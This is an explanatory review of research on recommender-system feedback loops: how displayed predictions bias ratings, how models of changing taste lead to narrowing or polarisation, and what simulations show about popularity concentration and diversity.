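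### When a high score attracts the wrong audience

Private tastes can push errors in the opposite direction, towards overrating the less popular item. Schmit and Riquelme (2017), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, model a platform that displays a score for each item. Users combine the score with what they know about themselves, for instance that a hotel is close to their conference:

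choice = the item with the highest (displayed score + private preference)

rating = true quality + private preference + noise

The platform averages the ratings to get each film's next score, but it has no data on users' private preferences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two films have true qualities of 3.2 and 3.0 stars, and that each user has a 50% chance of a private reason to like each film, worth one extra star. While the better film has the higher score, it attracts everyone except users with a private reason to like only the other film. Two-thirds of its viewers then have a private reason to like it, and it averages 3.87 stars. The other film attracts only people with a private reason to like it, so it averages 4.0. Once its score is higher, it also attracts users with a private reason to like both films or neither, and its average falls. The two scores end up close together,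 and a steady share of users keeps choosing the worse film.

This happens in the example whenever the true gap is under a third of a star. Schmit and Riquelme prove the general version for all-or-nothing preferences like these, and find similar results in simulations with other kinds. More data doesn't help, because the averages converge on the wrong values. The usual exploration algorithms don't help either, because they rely on the same averages.

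But if the ratings left out the private preference, plain averages would be enough, because users' tastes vary and someone would have a reason to try even a low-scoring item. The hot stove effect should also be weaker where tastes vary widely and users can find items without the recommender's help, since an underestimate becomes permanent only if nobody has a reason to ignore the score. The proof requires that private preferences are sometimes strong enough to outweigh the largest possible gap between two scores, which is a strong assumption for a film that most users have never heard of.

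### Distorted data and changed taste

All the models so far assume that people's tastes stay fixed and only the data is wrong, but recommendations might also change the tastes. A system may predict that Joe loves war films because his ratings overstate how much he likes them, or because he came to love them after watching thirty that it recommended. Both count as preference bias, but a better measurement of his taste would expose an error in the first case and confirm the prediction in the second. In the second case, the system's prediction error may fall while Joe moves further from the tastes he would otherwise have had.

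Curmei (2024), in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, uses separate updating rules for the system's model of the user and the user's true preference. She points out that a system can achieve high engagement by making people more predictable, without getting better at predicting them. The models below all allow true preferences to change, and differ mainly in what those preferences move towards.

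### Interest that feeds on itself

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, track one user's interest in one item that the system shows again and again. In their simplest version, with μ for interest,

μ(t+1) = (1 + k) × μ(t) + b

where k is the strength of the feedback and b is a constant push. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. If k is above 0, it grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at that resting point. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 0.5 becomes 1.3 after ten showings and about 59 after fifty. An initial dislike grows just as fast in the other direction.

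They call interest *degenerate* when it moves arbitrarily far from where it began, and they prove that this can happen under much looser conditions than the linear formula. If an interest above some threshold always has some chance of rising, and one below it always has some chance of falling, interest will sooner or later reach extreme values, though it may come back. It stays there if, in addition, its steps are limited in size and the average push outwards never dies away.

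The choice of recommendation algorithm affects how quickly a user's interests become extreme. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at a time and whose interest in each item shown changed slightly depending on whether they clicked it. Under every algorithm except random choice, the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. An algorithm that knew the user's interests exactly drove them to extremes faster than algorithms that had to learn them, so greater accuracy made the problem worse in this model. Random recommendations also drove interests to extremes eventually, but they were the slowest to do so. Adding a little noise to the algorithm with exact knowledge sped up the process, because it then happened to recommend items with stronger feedback.

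The outcome in these models depends on the sign of k, and these papers report no measurement of it on a real platform. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) bases its alternative models on known psychological effects. *Mere exposure*, the tendency to like what one has met more often, suggests a positive k. Much of the evidence for it comes from meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who don't speak Japanese, so it may not apply to a streaming service. Boredom and *hedonic adaptation*, the tendency to get used to a pleasure and drift back to one's usual level of satisfaction, suggest a negative k. The choice of effect therefore largely determines a model's conclusion.

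### Users who stay ahead of the prediction

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that the model of Jiang and colleagues has no rule for what the system recommends, and treats items as unrelated, so that liking one film reveals nothing about similar ones. Their own model uses matrix factorization. The system converts an item's score for the user, s, into a predicted probability that the user will like the item, and recommends high-scoring items more often. The user then likes the item with a slightly different probability:

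true probability = predicted probability + γ × (room left) × 2.33 × s × exp(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how impressionable the user is, and "room left" keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a score of 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 79%. If the score is negative, the true chance is lower than predicted. The system adjusts the user's factors to close the gap, but the formula then applies to the new score, so the gap opens again.

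It follows that, as long as the items differ from one another along every trait, only a user with no preferences at all stays unchanged, and everyone else's recorded preferences grow stronger overall at every step. If the traits are also uncorrelated across the catalogue, each score moves further from zero and keeps its sign. In simulations with 100,000 items, users who leaned towards a rare type of content received more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Similar but more common items led the recommendations to it. Kalimeris and his co-authors had policy-violating or borderline videos in mind, and then tested a remedy on Facebook.

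The result depends mostly on the assumption that users' responses always go beyond the prediction, as when *a* is above 1 in the anchoring example, so no prediction can ever be right. Anchoring experiments don't support this assumption, since participants moved only part of the way towards a displayed number. But those experiments measured ratings of single items in one session, and a slow change of taste over months could be quite different.

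The proof also shows the direction of change but not its speed, as Kalimeris and colleagues acknowledge. The extra push fades for strong preferences, and at a score of 3 the part of the formula after "room left" is below 0.001. Growth at that score would be almost too slow to notice, though the system already predicts a 95% chance of a like.

### Tastes that move towards what the system shows

In Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, preferences cannot grow without limit. A user's taste is a direction in the space of traits, always of length 1, and so is each item. After every recommendation,

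new taste = old taste + η × (match between taste and item) × item

and the result is rescaled to length 1. The match runs from −1 to 1, and η sets how easily the user changes. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, more strongly the more they like or dislike them. If Joe starts with a match of 0.5 to some film and the system keeps recommending films just like it, with η = 0.1, the match is 0.83 after ten recommendations and 0.97 after twenty.

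This makes it almost trivial to please users. The system only has to find something Joe mildly likes and keep recommending it, and his taste will shift toward it. The total enjoyment he loses, compared with perfect recommendations, stays below a fixed limit however long this continues. A platform that measures itself by engagement would therefore see excellent results while learning almost nothing about him.

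The spread of opinions across the population changes too. In earlier models of this type, everyone saw the same content, and opinions split towards two opposite poles. With personalised recommendations, users instead cluster around the item nearest to each of them, and the small differences within each cluster disappear. Dean and Morgenstern call this *mode collapse*.

If a system keeps recommending the closest available item, the user's taste still moves to that item. Mixing items can prevent this. If Joe's taste lies between two films, the system can choose between them at random each time, with probabilities set so that their pulls balance around his initial taste. Dean and Morgenstern prove that this keeps his taste close to its starting point under demanding conditions: the system knows his initial taste, the catalogue has items whose pulls can balance around it, and he becomes less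 impressionable over time.

The control-theory treatment by De Pasquale and colleagues reduces the problem to a single number. A user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1, and each recommendation r pulls it a fraction α of the way:

x(t+1) = (1 − α) × x(t) + α × r(t)

The system recommends r = 1 to users above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, two users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach 0.98 and 0.02 after thirty recommendations. As in anchoring, the equation moves each opinion part of the way toward the recommended content, which doesn't amplify anything by itself. The opinions polarize because the system offers only the two extremes. If it recommended content that matched each user's opinion exactly, no opinion would change.

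De Pasquale and colleagues add diversity by replacing a share ε of recommendations with random ones, which keeps opinions away from 0 and 1 but lowers engagement somewhat. Small shares have only a modest effect on opinions. With ε = 0.2, the average recommendation to a user above the midpoint is 0.9, so opinions hover around 0.9 and 0.1 unless a run of random items moves someone across the midpoint. Engagement falls because they assume that people engage only with what they agree with, though they note that people also engage with things that enrage them.

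### Which conclusions depend on which assumptions

Unlimited growth of preference matters less than it seems to. No real interest grows exponentially forever, and Jiang and colleagues restate their result for interests on a limited scale, where an interest is degenerate if it gets arbitrarily close to either end, as when a click probability approaches 0 or 1. The restated result does not hold if interest levels off at, say, 0.8. Dean and Morgenstern find narrowing even with preferences of constant strength, so it does not require growth.

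Without exploration, underestimates become permanent, and even modest exploration helps prevent this. Exploration is less reliable at preventing shifts in users' tastes. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, random recommendations only delay the extremes, because each showing strengthens the user's existing interest or dislike. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a carefully balanced mixture of items can keep a taste stable. Variety therefore protects a user only if the items' effects on taste cancel out, and a random selection from a lopsided catalogue won't achieve that.

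All the models of changing taste start from a fixed set of items, and most also fix the items' traits. Curmei justifies the fixed traits by noting that one person's ratings hardly affect how the system describes a film. That is reasonable for one user but less so if thousands of users' tastes drift together. The assumption of a fixed catalogue matters more. Jiang and colleagues show that if new items keep arriving at a steady rate or faster, the system can cap how often it shows each one, and users' interests don't have to become extreme. Music and video services do add items constantly. But new items have no ratings, so a catalogue that grows fast enough to keep tastes from becoming extreme also contains many items that the system may rarely show again after one unlucky early rating.

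## Simulations of rating bias in a system that keeps retraining

Equations for anchoring stay manageable because they describe one film or one user at a time. On a real service, one model learns from thousands of people with different tastes who choose from a changing catalogue. A simulation can include more of this. Artificial users consume and rate items, a recommender trains on the ratings, and the cycle repeats many times.

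In *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*, published online in 2023 and in print in 2024, Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius used simulations to study how preference pollution affects a recommender that keeps training on polluted ratings. A 2022 review by Adomavicius and colleagues had left this question open, but two of its authors were already working on it. The first version of the simulation paper dates from March 2021, a few weeks after the review reached its journal.

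### One round of the simulation

The paper builds on a framework that Zhang and colleagues developed for *Consumption and Performance* and that Adomavicius and colleagues outlined in 2021. It uses *agent-based modelling*, in which researchers write rules for individual agents, run them together and observe the overall result. Here the agents are the users and the recommender. No rule directly reduces diversity, for example, so if diversity falls, the cause is how the rules combine.

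Each user has true preferences, a period of activity, a frequency of consumption, a strategy for choosing items, a way of turning an experience into a rating, and a probability of submitting that rating. Each item has a description of its content, a date when it becomes available and a lifespan. The recommender has a method for predicting ratings, a method for ranking items, and a database of the ratings it has received. A run then goes like this:

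1. The program creates the users, the catalogue, some initial ratings and a first set of recommendations for each user.
2. Some of the users consume an item, which they pick according to their strategy.
3. Each of them decides on a rating, and some submit it.
4. The recommender adds the new ratings to its database and prepares the next recommendations.
5. The program updates which users and items are active.
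6. The program records the accuracy of the predictions, along with other measures, and goes back to step 2.

In step 3, the researchers can compare a user's true preference with the prediction and with the rating the user submits, which is the main advantage over a live platform. Step 5 lets new items arrive during the run, which most models of changing taste don't allow.

Simulators such as RecSim and RecoGym look similar, but developers use them to test and compare recommenders based on *reinforcement learning* (learning by trial and reward) without experimenting on real users. Adomavicius and colleagues consider such simulators a poor fit for studying large, varied populations.

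### The performance paradox

Zhang and colleagues focused on step 2. They compared populations that chose items in different ways, including by personalised recommendations, popularity, and a mixture of the two. They did not study rating bias, so their results show the problems that people's choices alone can cause.

Relying on recommendations helped users discover relevant items. But it also reduced the variety of what the system later recommended and what people consumed, and slowed improvement in the system's predictions. Together, these effects make up the "performance paradox".

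Descriptions of the paradox differ on how much it harms accuracy. The 2021 outline of the framework describes the system's quality, measured partly by accuracy, as diminishing over time. The published abstract of *Consumption and Performance* describes a slower rate of improvement, which is a milder claim and safer to rely on. In that case the system still gets better, and its users may never notice that it could have learned faster.

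An invented example shows how recommendations can help a user but slow the system's learning. A catalogue has ten genres, and the system's initial guess about how much Joe likes each one is typically off by one star. A single rating, taken as a measure of his taste for the genre, is also off by about one star. The system makes the best possible use of his ratings. If Joe watches two films from every genre, the typical error falls to 0.58 stars in each. If he instead follows the recommendations and watches ten films from each of the two genres that look best, the error falls to 0.30 stars in those two but stays at one star in the other eight, for a typical error of 0.90 stars across the catalogue. Joe has probably enjoyed his films more, but the system has learned less about him from the same number of ratings.

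Users did better when they combined personalised recommendations with popularity-based ones. The relevance of what they consumed improved substantially over time, an effect Zhang and colleagues call "quality-rises-to-the-top". They did not find this effect when users chose by popularity alone.

The likely reason is that popularity is only informative if people had good grounds for their choices. In the artificial music market of Salganik and colleagues, visible download counts turned early luck into lasting success, because later visitors partly followed earlier ones. If some users instead reach an item because it suits their tastes, its popularity better reflects how good it is, and a list of popular items becomes a better guide for everyone. This only works if people's tastes overlap, because otherwise no item has a general quality for its popularity to reflect.

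Zhang and colleagues report that the mixture improves relevance. They don't claim the same for diversity, and a strategy that sends people to popular items could easily reduce diversity.

The results also mean that the same algorithm can perform differently depending on how its users choose. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers to compare the system's recommendations with what users picked, work out which strategies the users follow, and adjust the system to those strategies. A platform can only do this if it records both its recommendations and users' choices.

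### Adding bias to the ratings

Zhou and her co-authors studied step 3. In their simulation, users see the system's prediction, and it influences the rating they submit after consuming the item. This causes bias even without tampering, because no method predicts perfectly. Some predictions are too high and others too low, and ratings shift in the same direction as these errors. The researchers then varied the size of the bias and tracked the system's performance over time.

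The earlier calculation for anchoring used a simple rule of this kind, in which each rating moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the prediction.

Zhou and colleagues found that preference bias significantly reduced prediction accuracy, consumption relevance and diversity over time. Users consumed items that were less varied and suited them less well.

Readers can infer little about the size of the effect from the word "significantly" here, because researchers can repeat a simulation as often as they like, and with enough runs even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. The finding is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for how much users of a real service would notice it.

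This result differs from the earlier calculation, in which anchoring only delayed the correction of an error, because that calculation started with one mistaken rating and added no further errors. A real recommender keeps making errors because its algorithm has limitations that more data won't remove.

Suppose an algorithm trained on honest ratings would always predict half a star too much for a certain film, perhaps because it treats all sequels alike. Viewers see the prediction and move 40% of the way towards it, so their ratings are 0.2 stars too high. The system retrains on these ratings and again adds its own half star, which makes the next prediction 0.7 stars too high. The one after that is 0.78 stars too high. If s is the algorithm's own error, the total error settles at

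s / (1 − a)

which is 0.83 stars in this case. The endpoint is the same if the system keeps all its old ratings, though it takes longer to get there.

| Pull towards the prediction (a) | Error after many rounds | Part due to anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

In this example, the bias grows for a few rounds and then persists. This pattern depends on the algorithm making the same error each time. If its errors pointed in a different direction at every retraining, they would partly cancel out.

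The example also helps to explain a finding by Zhou and colleagues that large biases do disproportionately more harm than small ones. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences* found that people respond linearly to altered predictions, but retraining can turn that linear response into disproportionate damage. In the table, doubling the pull from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the part due to anchoring from 0.13 to 0.33 stars, and doubling it again raises that part to two stars.

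Ranked lists may be another source of nonlinearity in the published simulation. If the best film for Joe has a predicted rating of 4.6 and the next best has 4.2, an error of 0.3 stars in one rating leaves their order unchanged and does him no harm, but an error of 0.5 stars can put the wrong film first.

Zhou and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that a system does not quickly correct itself, but they are less clear on whether the damage levels off. Adomavicius and colleagues summarise the simulations as a loop in which "continuously more noisy data is propagated in the system". That could mean that individual ratings become less and less accurate, or that the database fills with ratings that are about equally biased. The second reading would fit the example above, where the error soon stops growing.

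### Which items the bias affects most

Zhou and colleagues found that preference bias had larger effects on less popular items and on items with less distinctive content.

The result for unpopular items matches the mathematical models, in which rarely rated items also fared worst. Anchoring probably makes this worse. The predictions viewers see tend to be less accurate for a film with five ratings than for a hit, and each biased rating then makes up a fifth or a sixth of the film's ratings.

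The result for less distinctive items is harder to explain. One possible cause is competition between similar items. A film unlike anything else in the catalogue may remain the obvious choice for people who like that kind of film even if its predicted rating drops by 0.2 stars. A conventional romantic comedy may have 50 rivals with almost the same predicted rating, so the same drop could move it from fifth place to thirtieth. Another possibility is that errors spread between similar items, because collaborative filtering partly infers the appeal of one romantic comedy from the ratings of others. Both explanations are guesses, but they suggest different remedies. A platform could address competition by varying which of the near-equal films it shows, but if errors spread, it would need better ratings for the whole group.

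In either case, an average over the whole catalogue can hide the problem. Popular items account for most consumption, so a measure weighted by consumption mainly reflects the items that the bias affects least.

### Brief, deliberate distortions

An earlier version of the study also covered deliberate distortion, such as a company inflating the predictions it displays for its most profitable items or an outsider tampering with the system to promote a product. In the working paper, Zhou and colleagues report that such changes substantially worsened the damage from preference bias, even when they affected only a few items for a short time, and that they had long-lasting effects on what users consumed. The announcement of a December 2021 talk by Jingjing Zhang at Temple University includes the same result.

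The abstract of the published article no longer mentions this result and instead describes tests of ways to correct biased ratings. The omission is not a retraction, since authors often shorten or drop parts of a paper during review for reasons unrelated to whether a result is right. Still, the result deserves less weight than the findings that appear in both versions.

A temporary bias in displayed predictions could plausibly have a lasting effect on items with few ratings. Suppose a film has 20 unbiased ratings, and their average is an accurate prediction. The service then adds one star to the prediction it displays to the next ten viewers. With a pull of 0.35, these viewers give ratings that are 0.35 to 0.39 stars too high, which leaves the film's average 0.12 stars too high. The service then goes back to displaying the unaltered average, but this still influences later viewers, so it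 takes about 57 more ratings to halve the error, compared with 30 if there were no anchoring. For a film that few people watch, this could take years. A film with 20,000 ratings would hardly be affected.

Because of the hot stove effect, lowering a prediction could do more lasting damage than raising it. In a system with collaborative filtering, the false ratings would also change predictions for films similar to the few that the company or the outsider chose, and for people with similar tastes.

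If users lost trust in the system, as the MovieLens experiments suggest they might, the anchoring would probably weaken and the correction would speed up. In 2021, Adomavicius and colleagues noted that there was little research on how bad recommendations affect trust in the long term.

### What the design isolates and what it assumes

Simulations let researchers run the same market with and without the bias. If the users, the catalogue and all the other rules are the same, a consistent difference between the runs must come from the bias. Salganik and his co-authors needed thousands of people to observe a few histories of one small market. A program can produce hundreds of histories overnight and continue each one for longer than people would stay interested in an experiment.

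However, the researchers have to choose the strength and form of the bias. Their simulations can show the long-term effects of that assumed bias, but the evidence that displayed predictions pull ratings comes from laboratory experiments. Zhang and Adomavicius also co-wrote the main experiments, so the evidence for the bias and for its long-term effects comes partly from the same people.

The choice of strength for the pull matters a great deal if the damage is nonlinear. The pull was 0.35 in the joke experiment and about 0.2 in the television experiments without a warning. In the example of the overrated sequel, a pull of 0.35 adds 0.27 stars to the error in the long run, a pull of 0.2 adds 0.13, and a pull of 0.1 adds only 0.06. Anyone applying the simulation results to a particular service would first need to measure the pull on that service.

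The form of the bias is even less certain. The experiments mostly measured responses to predictions that researchers had raised or lowered, whereas the bias under normal use comes from unaltered predictions. In the joke and television studies, unaltered predictions pulled ratings together much less than a 35% pull would imply, even though people can't tell the two kinds of prediction apart. A simulation that applies the full effect to every ordinary prediction error may therefore exaggerate the bias under normal use. This is less of a concern for deliberate distortions, which closely resemble what the experimenters did.

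Simulations also make assumptions about how much people depend on the recommender. Ferraro, Jannach and Serra (2020), in *Exploring Longitudinal Effects of Session-based Recommendations*, simulated music recommendations based on what a listener has played in the current session. They assumed that every recorded interaction came from a recommendation, and they acknowledge that this amplified the effects they observed. Real listeners also search for songs, hear them in bars and get them from friends. Simulations of rating bias have the same problem, because people who find items on their own supply ratings that the system would otherwise never receive, and some of them will not have seen a prediction before rating.

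The results also apply most directly to services like the one Zhou and colleagues study, where people see a predicted rating and then submit their own. Such services have become less common. Adomavicius and colleagues note that Netflix has moved to match scores and thumbs. Lists without numbers produced no detectable bias in the experiments, so for a service that displays only such lists, the best estimate of *a* is close to zero and the simulated damage from anchoring should largely disappear.

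Sites that collect star ratings and display the average, such as Amazon (five stars) and the film database IMDb (ten stars), remain vulnerable. In the joke experiments, average ratings shifted people's answers about as much as personalised predictions did. Averages may even be worse in one respect, because an average that is too high pulls everyone who sees it in the same direction. Personalised predictions can be too high for one user and too low for another, so their effects on a film's ratings may partly cancel out.

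Simulations of rating bias can't show how feedback loops behave on platforms that learn only from purchases or plays. Feedback loops on those platforms depend on which items people choose and how those choices affect the next recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues simulate this process for shopping and music listening.

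## Simulations of choices, popularity and variety

Exposure bias can distort preference data even if every user reports their tastes honestly, because people choose largely from what the system already favoured. Simulations of this process without anchoring give conflicting results on whether it narrows what each person consumes, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people choose and compare the outcome with different baselines.

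### Random picks from a top-ten list

In *What recommenders recommend*, Jannach, Lerche and colleagues (2015) started with about 404,000 real film ratings from MovieLens. In each round, a recommender made a top-ten list for each of 4,896 users. Each user picked one film from the list at random and gave it a rating drawn at random from the overall mix of ratings in the data. The recommender then retrained. After 50 rounds, the simulation had added about 245,000 artificial ratings.

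These users had no tastes, so differences between runs came from the algorithms. The Gini coefficient of ratings per film began at 0.49. It rose strongly when the system recommended the most-rated films, and also under BPR (Bayesian Personalized Ranking), a personalised method that learns to order items. It fell under a nearest-neighbour method and under one that matched plot summaries. Two versions of another model, which differed only in training procedure, moved the Gini coefficient in opposite directions.

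BPR made the ratings more concentrated even though it recommended nearly every film in the catalogue to at least one user, so a platform can't rule out concentration by counting how many items it recommends. The effect also depended on the dataset, as one matrix factorization method made the MovieLens ratings slightly more concentrated but the Yahoo Movies ratings less concentrated.

Jannach and colleagues warn that the design exaggerates concentration, because every new rating goes to a film in someone's top ten. They were more interested in whether algorithms differ than in the size of the effect.

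### Similar users who become more similar

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, gave their 100 simulated users real tastes. Each user can judge most of an item's value in advance (98% on average) and picks the item with the highest

(position in the list)^−0.8 × (value as the user judges it)

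An item in tenth place has to look about 6.3 times as good as the item in first place. Nobody consumes the same item twice, and ten new items arrive every round.

The researchers measured how similar two users' histories are with the *Jaccard index*, the number of items both have consumed divided by the number that either has consumed. Two people with ten items each, four of them shared, have an index of 4/16 = 0.25. People with similar tastes should end up with similar items, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that the same pairs would have under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences.

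When the recommender was trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly too alike, then gradually returned to the ideal level of similarity. When it was retrained every round, the excess similarity kept growing, without a matching gain in how much users got out of their choices. This comparison is the clearest evidence in these simulations that the feedback loop itself matters, because both versions made recommendations but only one kept learning from their effects. The paper's title claims "decreases utility", which is stronger than the abstract's statement that behaviour became more homogeneous "without increasing utility".

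Users who did worst relative to the ideal system tended to be those who had become most like their nearest neighbour. The similarity may not have caused their poor results, because a system that misjudges someone's tastes will both serve them badly and steer them towards other people's items.

*T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a toolkit for such simulations, includes a replication with 400 runs per algorithm instead of ten. It also found far more homogenisation with repeated training. But the team worked from the published description alone, which didn't make clear, for example, whether a new item would appear again after a user had passed it over. They ruled out many possible versions before settling on the one whose results looked most like the original, so the agreement is less impressive than it sounds. (The original paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 rounds, but its training schedules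 add up to 100.)

### Test users without preferences

If a user of a real service watches mostly hits, the recommender may have promoted those, or the user may like hits. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) separated the two explanations by simulating users who picked at random from whatever the system offered and always gave positive feedback. Any trend in what such users consume can't come from their own preferences. The researchers, most of them at Google, did not try to make the simulated users realistic, and argue that a realistic model of users is at least as hard to build as a good recommender.

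The first simulation used matrix factorization on MovieLens to continue real users' histories for 150 steps. The first film added was much more popular than those in the user's history, but the popularity of the added films then declined for almost all users.

They also tested a large production system, a neural network that chose from millions of items. Each test user began with one random item, on average at the 50th percentile of popularity. The next item was about 33 percentile points higher. After 50 steps, users who had started in the least popular quarter of the catalogue were at the 82nd percentile on average, and those from the most popular quarter were at the 84th. The system took nearly everyone to fairly popular items at once and kept them there. But individual paths varied a lot, and about 40% trended upwards.

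Test users with preferences could partly steer the system. Those who favoured popular items soon reached the most popular ones, while those who avoided them ended up with items of middling popularity.

Two design choices limit the conclusions this test supports. The systems updated each user's profile after every choice but never retrained the underlying model, so one user's choices could not affect another user's recommendations. They also never recommended an item that the user had already chosen. A user who chooses 150 of MovieLens's 3,952 films uses up many of the popular ones, which may explain part of the decline. This hardly matters in a catalogue of millions, where the average trend was close to flat.

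### Two years of shopping and listening

The 2026 simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues include both retraining and repeat consumption. One dataset covers 1,021 Amazon customers and 1,448 items, which are evidently product categories such as coffee rather than single products. The other covers 366 users of the music site Last.fm and 9,254 artists. The simulations use six months of real records to set up each of eight algorithms, which range from a simple nearest-neighbour method to several neural networks. They then run day by day for 24 months, retraining the algorithm at the end of each month. Each simulated user consumes as many items each day as the real person did, so only the choice of items is simulated.

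A user who follows the recommender, with a probability set by the adoption rate, picks from its top 20, with higher-scoring items more likely. Otherwise the user picks independently from a pool that consists of items popular with everyone (40%), the user's own most frequent items (40%) and random items new to the user (20%). Within the pool, the chance of picking an item is proportional to exp(V/τ), where τ reflects how exploratory the user is and

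V = c + G × log(1 + s) + λ / (1 + s) + noise

Here s is the item's popularity, λ sets a small bonus for rare items, and G is the Gini coefficient of the user's past consumption. The term c, the user's average number of interactions, is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect the choice.

The formula for V doesn't include individual tastes, such as Joe's for coffee or Ana's for tea, although Barlacchi and colleagues describe V as the user's intrinsic preference. Personal taste enters only through the 40% of the pool that comes from the user's own history. Otherwise, users who "choose for themselves" mostly choose what is popular. In every comparison between high and low adoption, the alternative to the recommender is therefore a mixture of habit and popularity.

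### Where the concentration comes from

On Amazon, higher adoption generally made collective consumption more concentrated. The largest reported change was for SpectralCF, an algorithm that works on the network of links between users and items. Its collective Gini at the end of the two years was 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. With this algorithm, raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased purchases of coffee by 36% and reduced those of electrical outlets by 86%.

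The accuracy tests that Barlacchi and colleagues ran before the simulation explain much of this. SpectralCF's recommendations to all users together covered 1.7% of the catalogue, or about 25 categories. If every purchase fell evenly on 25 of 1,448 categories, the Gini would be 0.98, so 0.95 under full adoption is roughly what one would expect. Concentration also rose steeply under BPR and DCN-V2, which covered 7% and 4% of the catalogue. The other five algorithms covered between 39% and 71%. Much of the concentration may therefore reflect how few categories an algorithm recommended to begin with, which a platform could measure before any feedback loop had run.

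Last.fm fits this pattern. SpectralCF covered 57% of the catalogue there, more than any other algorithm, and adoption changed the collective Gini only mildly. Similarity between users rose by at most about 15% on Last.fm, while it more than doubled on Amazon under the three narrow algorithms.

Concentration also grew over time, but more and more slowly. Barlacchi and colleagues think the system was approaching a ceiling. This is more consistent with the models in which effects level off than with those in which they grow without limit.

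### The diversity paradox

Some researchers have reported that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but everyone's combined consumption less varied. This is known as the *diversity paradox*.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (October 2025) found this pattern in an earlier simulation with Amazon data, described in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. They compared both kinds of diversity across adoption rates at the end of 24 months. Individual diversity increased with adoption. As adoption rose from 0 to 1, the average individual Gini fell by between 11% and 35%, depending on the algorithm, so individual consumption became more even. Medium and heavy buyers accounted for nearly all of this change, while light buyers' purchases stayed about as varied as before. Collective diversity fell under most algorithms, by up to 28%.

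Four months later, the team reported that individual diversity consistently decreases over time. Both statements can be true of the same simulation. Suppose the individual Gini, where higher means less varied, develops like this (the numbers are invented):

| | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows recommendations | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Everybody follows recommendations | 0.40 | 0.50 |

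In the last column, recommendations are associated with more variety, but variety falls from left to right in both rows. The 2026 results roughly follow this pattern. Adoption mainly affected where the curves started, and they then rose in much the same way.

Barlacchi and colleagues now call the apparent gain in individual diversity "illusory", which seems too strong. The recommender's effect is the difference between runs with and without it at the same date, which is the comparison down the column. By that measure, the gain is real within the simulation. The newer paper adds that the gain doesn't stop the decline, so a platform that saw its users' habits narrowing could not conclude from this that recommendations had made them narrower than they would otherwise be.

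The gain in individual variety also may not mean that people discovered anything. On Last.fm, SpectralCF lowered the individual Gini but barely changed the number of listeners per artist, because people were spreading their plays more evenly over artists they already knew.

### Why variety falls without a recommender

In the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, the individual Gini also rose at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody picks anything from the system's lists. Something other than the recommendations must therefore have reduced variety in those runs.

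The rule for independent choices is one likely source, because it creates a feedback loop that runs through the simulated person's habits rather than the recommender. The more often Joe buys coffee, the more likely coffee is to be among the favourites in his pool. As his purchases become more concentrated, his G rises, and the formula gives more weight to popularity. With τ = 1, and ignoring noise and the rarity bonus, a user with a G of 0.5 is about 3.2 times as likely to pick an item with 99 past purchases as one with 9. At a G of 0.7, the ratio is 5.0.

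Some of the decline in individual diversity may also just reflect longer histories, because Barlacchi and colleagues define individual diversity over a user's consumption history. Suppose that every month a shopper buys coffee four times and one product she has never bought before. Her behaviour never changes, but the Gini of her whole purchase history is 0.30 after one month, 0.47 after two and 0.72 after a year, because the coffee purchases accumulate while every other product stays at one purchase.

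If the recommender contributed to the decline in variety, variety should fall faster at higher adoption rates. On Amazon, the curves had similar shapes at all adoption rates, which suggests that the recommender added little to the trend. On Last.fm, the curves varied slightly more.

Even the runs at zero adoption aren't free of recommendations, since Amazon's own system had already influenced the purchases that the simulation starts from.

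### Assumptions behind the disagreements

Whether a simulation allows *repeat consumption* affects what it can find. Chaney and colleagues let each user consume an item only once, so every item in a user's history has a count of one and the individual Gini is always zero. Their finding that users become too alike therefore can't contradict a finding that individuals' consumption becomes more even, because the measures have almost nothing in common. Ruling out repeats suits films and books but would be strange for coffee or music.

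The *choice rule* determines the baseline against which a recommender is judged. Chaney and colleagues compare each system with perfect recommendations, which almost any real system will fall short of. Barlacchi and colleagues compare it with people who follow habit and popularity, so a recommender can easily appear to broaden choices. If simulated people instead explored widely without recommendations, the same recommender might appear to narrow their choices. Neither of the team's papers tests this.

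Retraining closes the feedback loop, and only the comparison between single and repeated training isolates its effect. When Barlacchi and colleagues raise the adoption rate, users get more recommendations and the loop also gets stronger. A run with full adoption and no retraining would separate these two effects. Their 2025 paper lists retraining frequency as future work. The choice of training data may also matter. The earlier simulation retrained on the latest four months of data. The later one used the full history for the first year, then the latest twelve months plus the original data. BPR and SpectralCF made users only moderately more alike in the earlier simulation, but more than twice as alike in the later one. The two simulations also differ in their users and settings, so the training window is only one possible reason.

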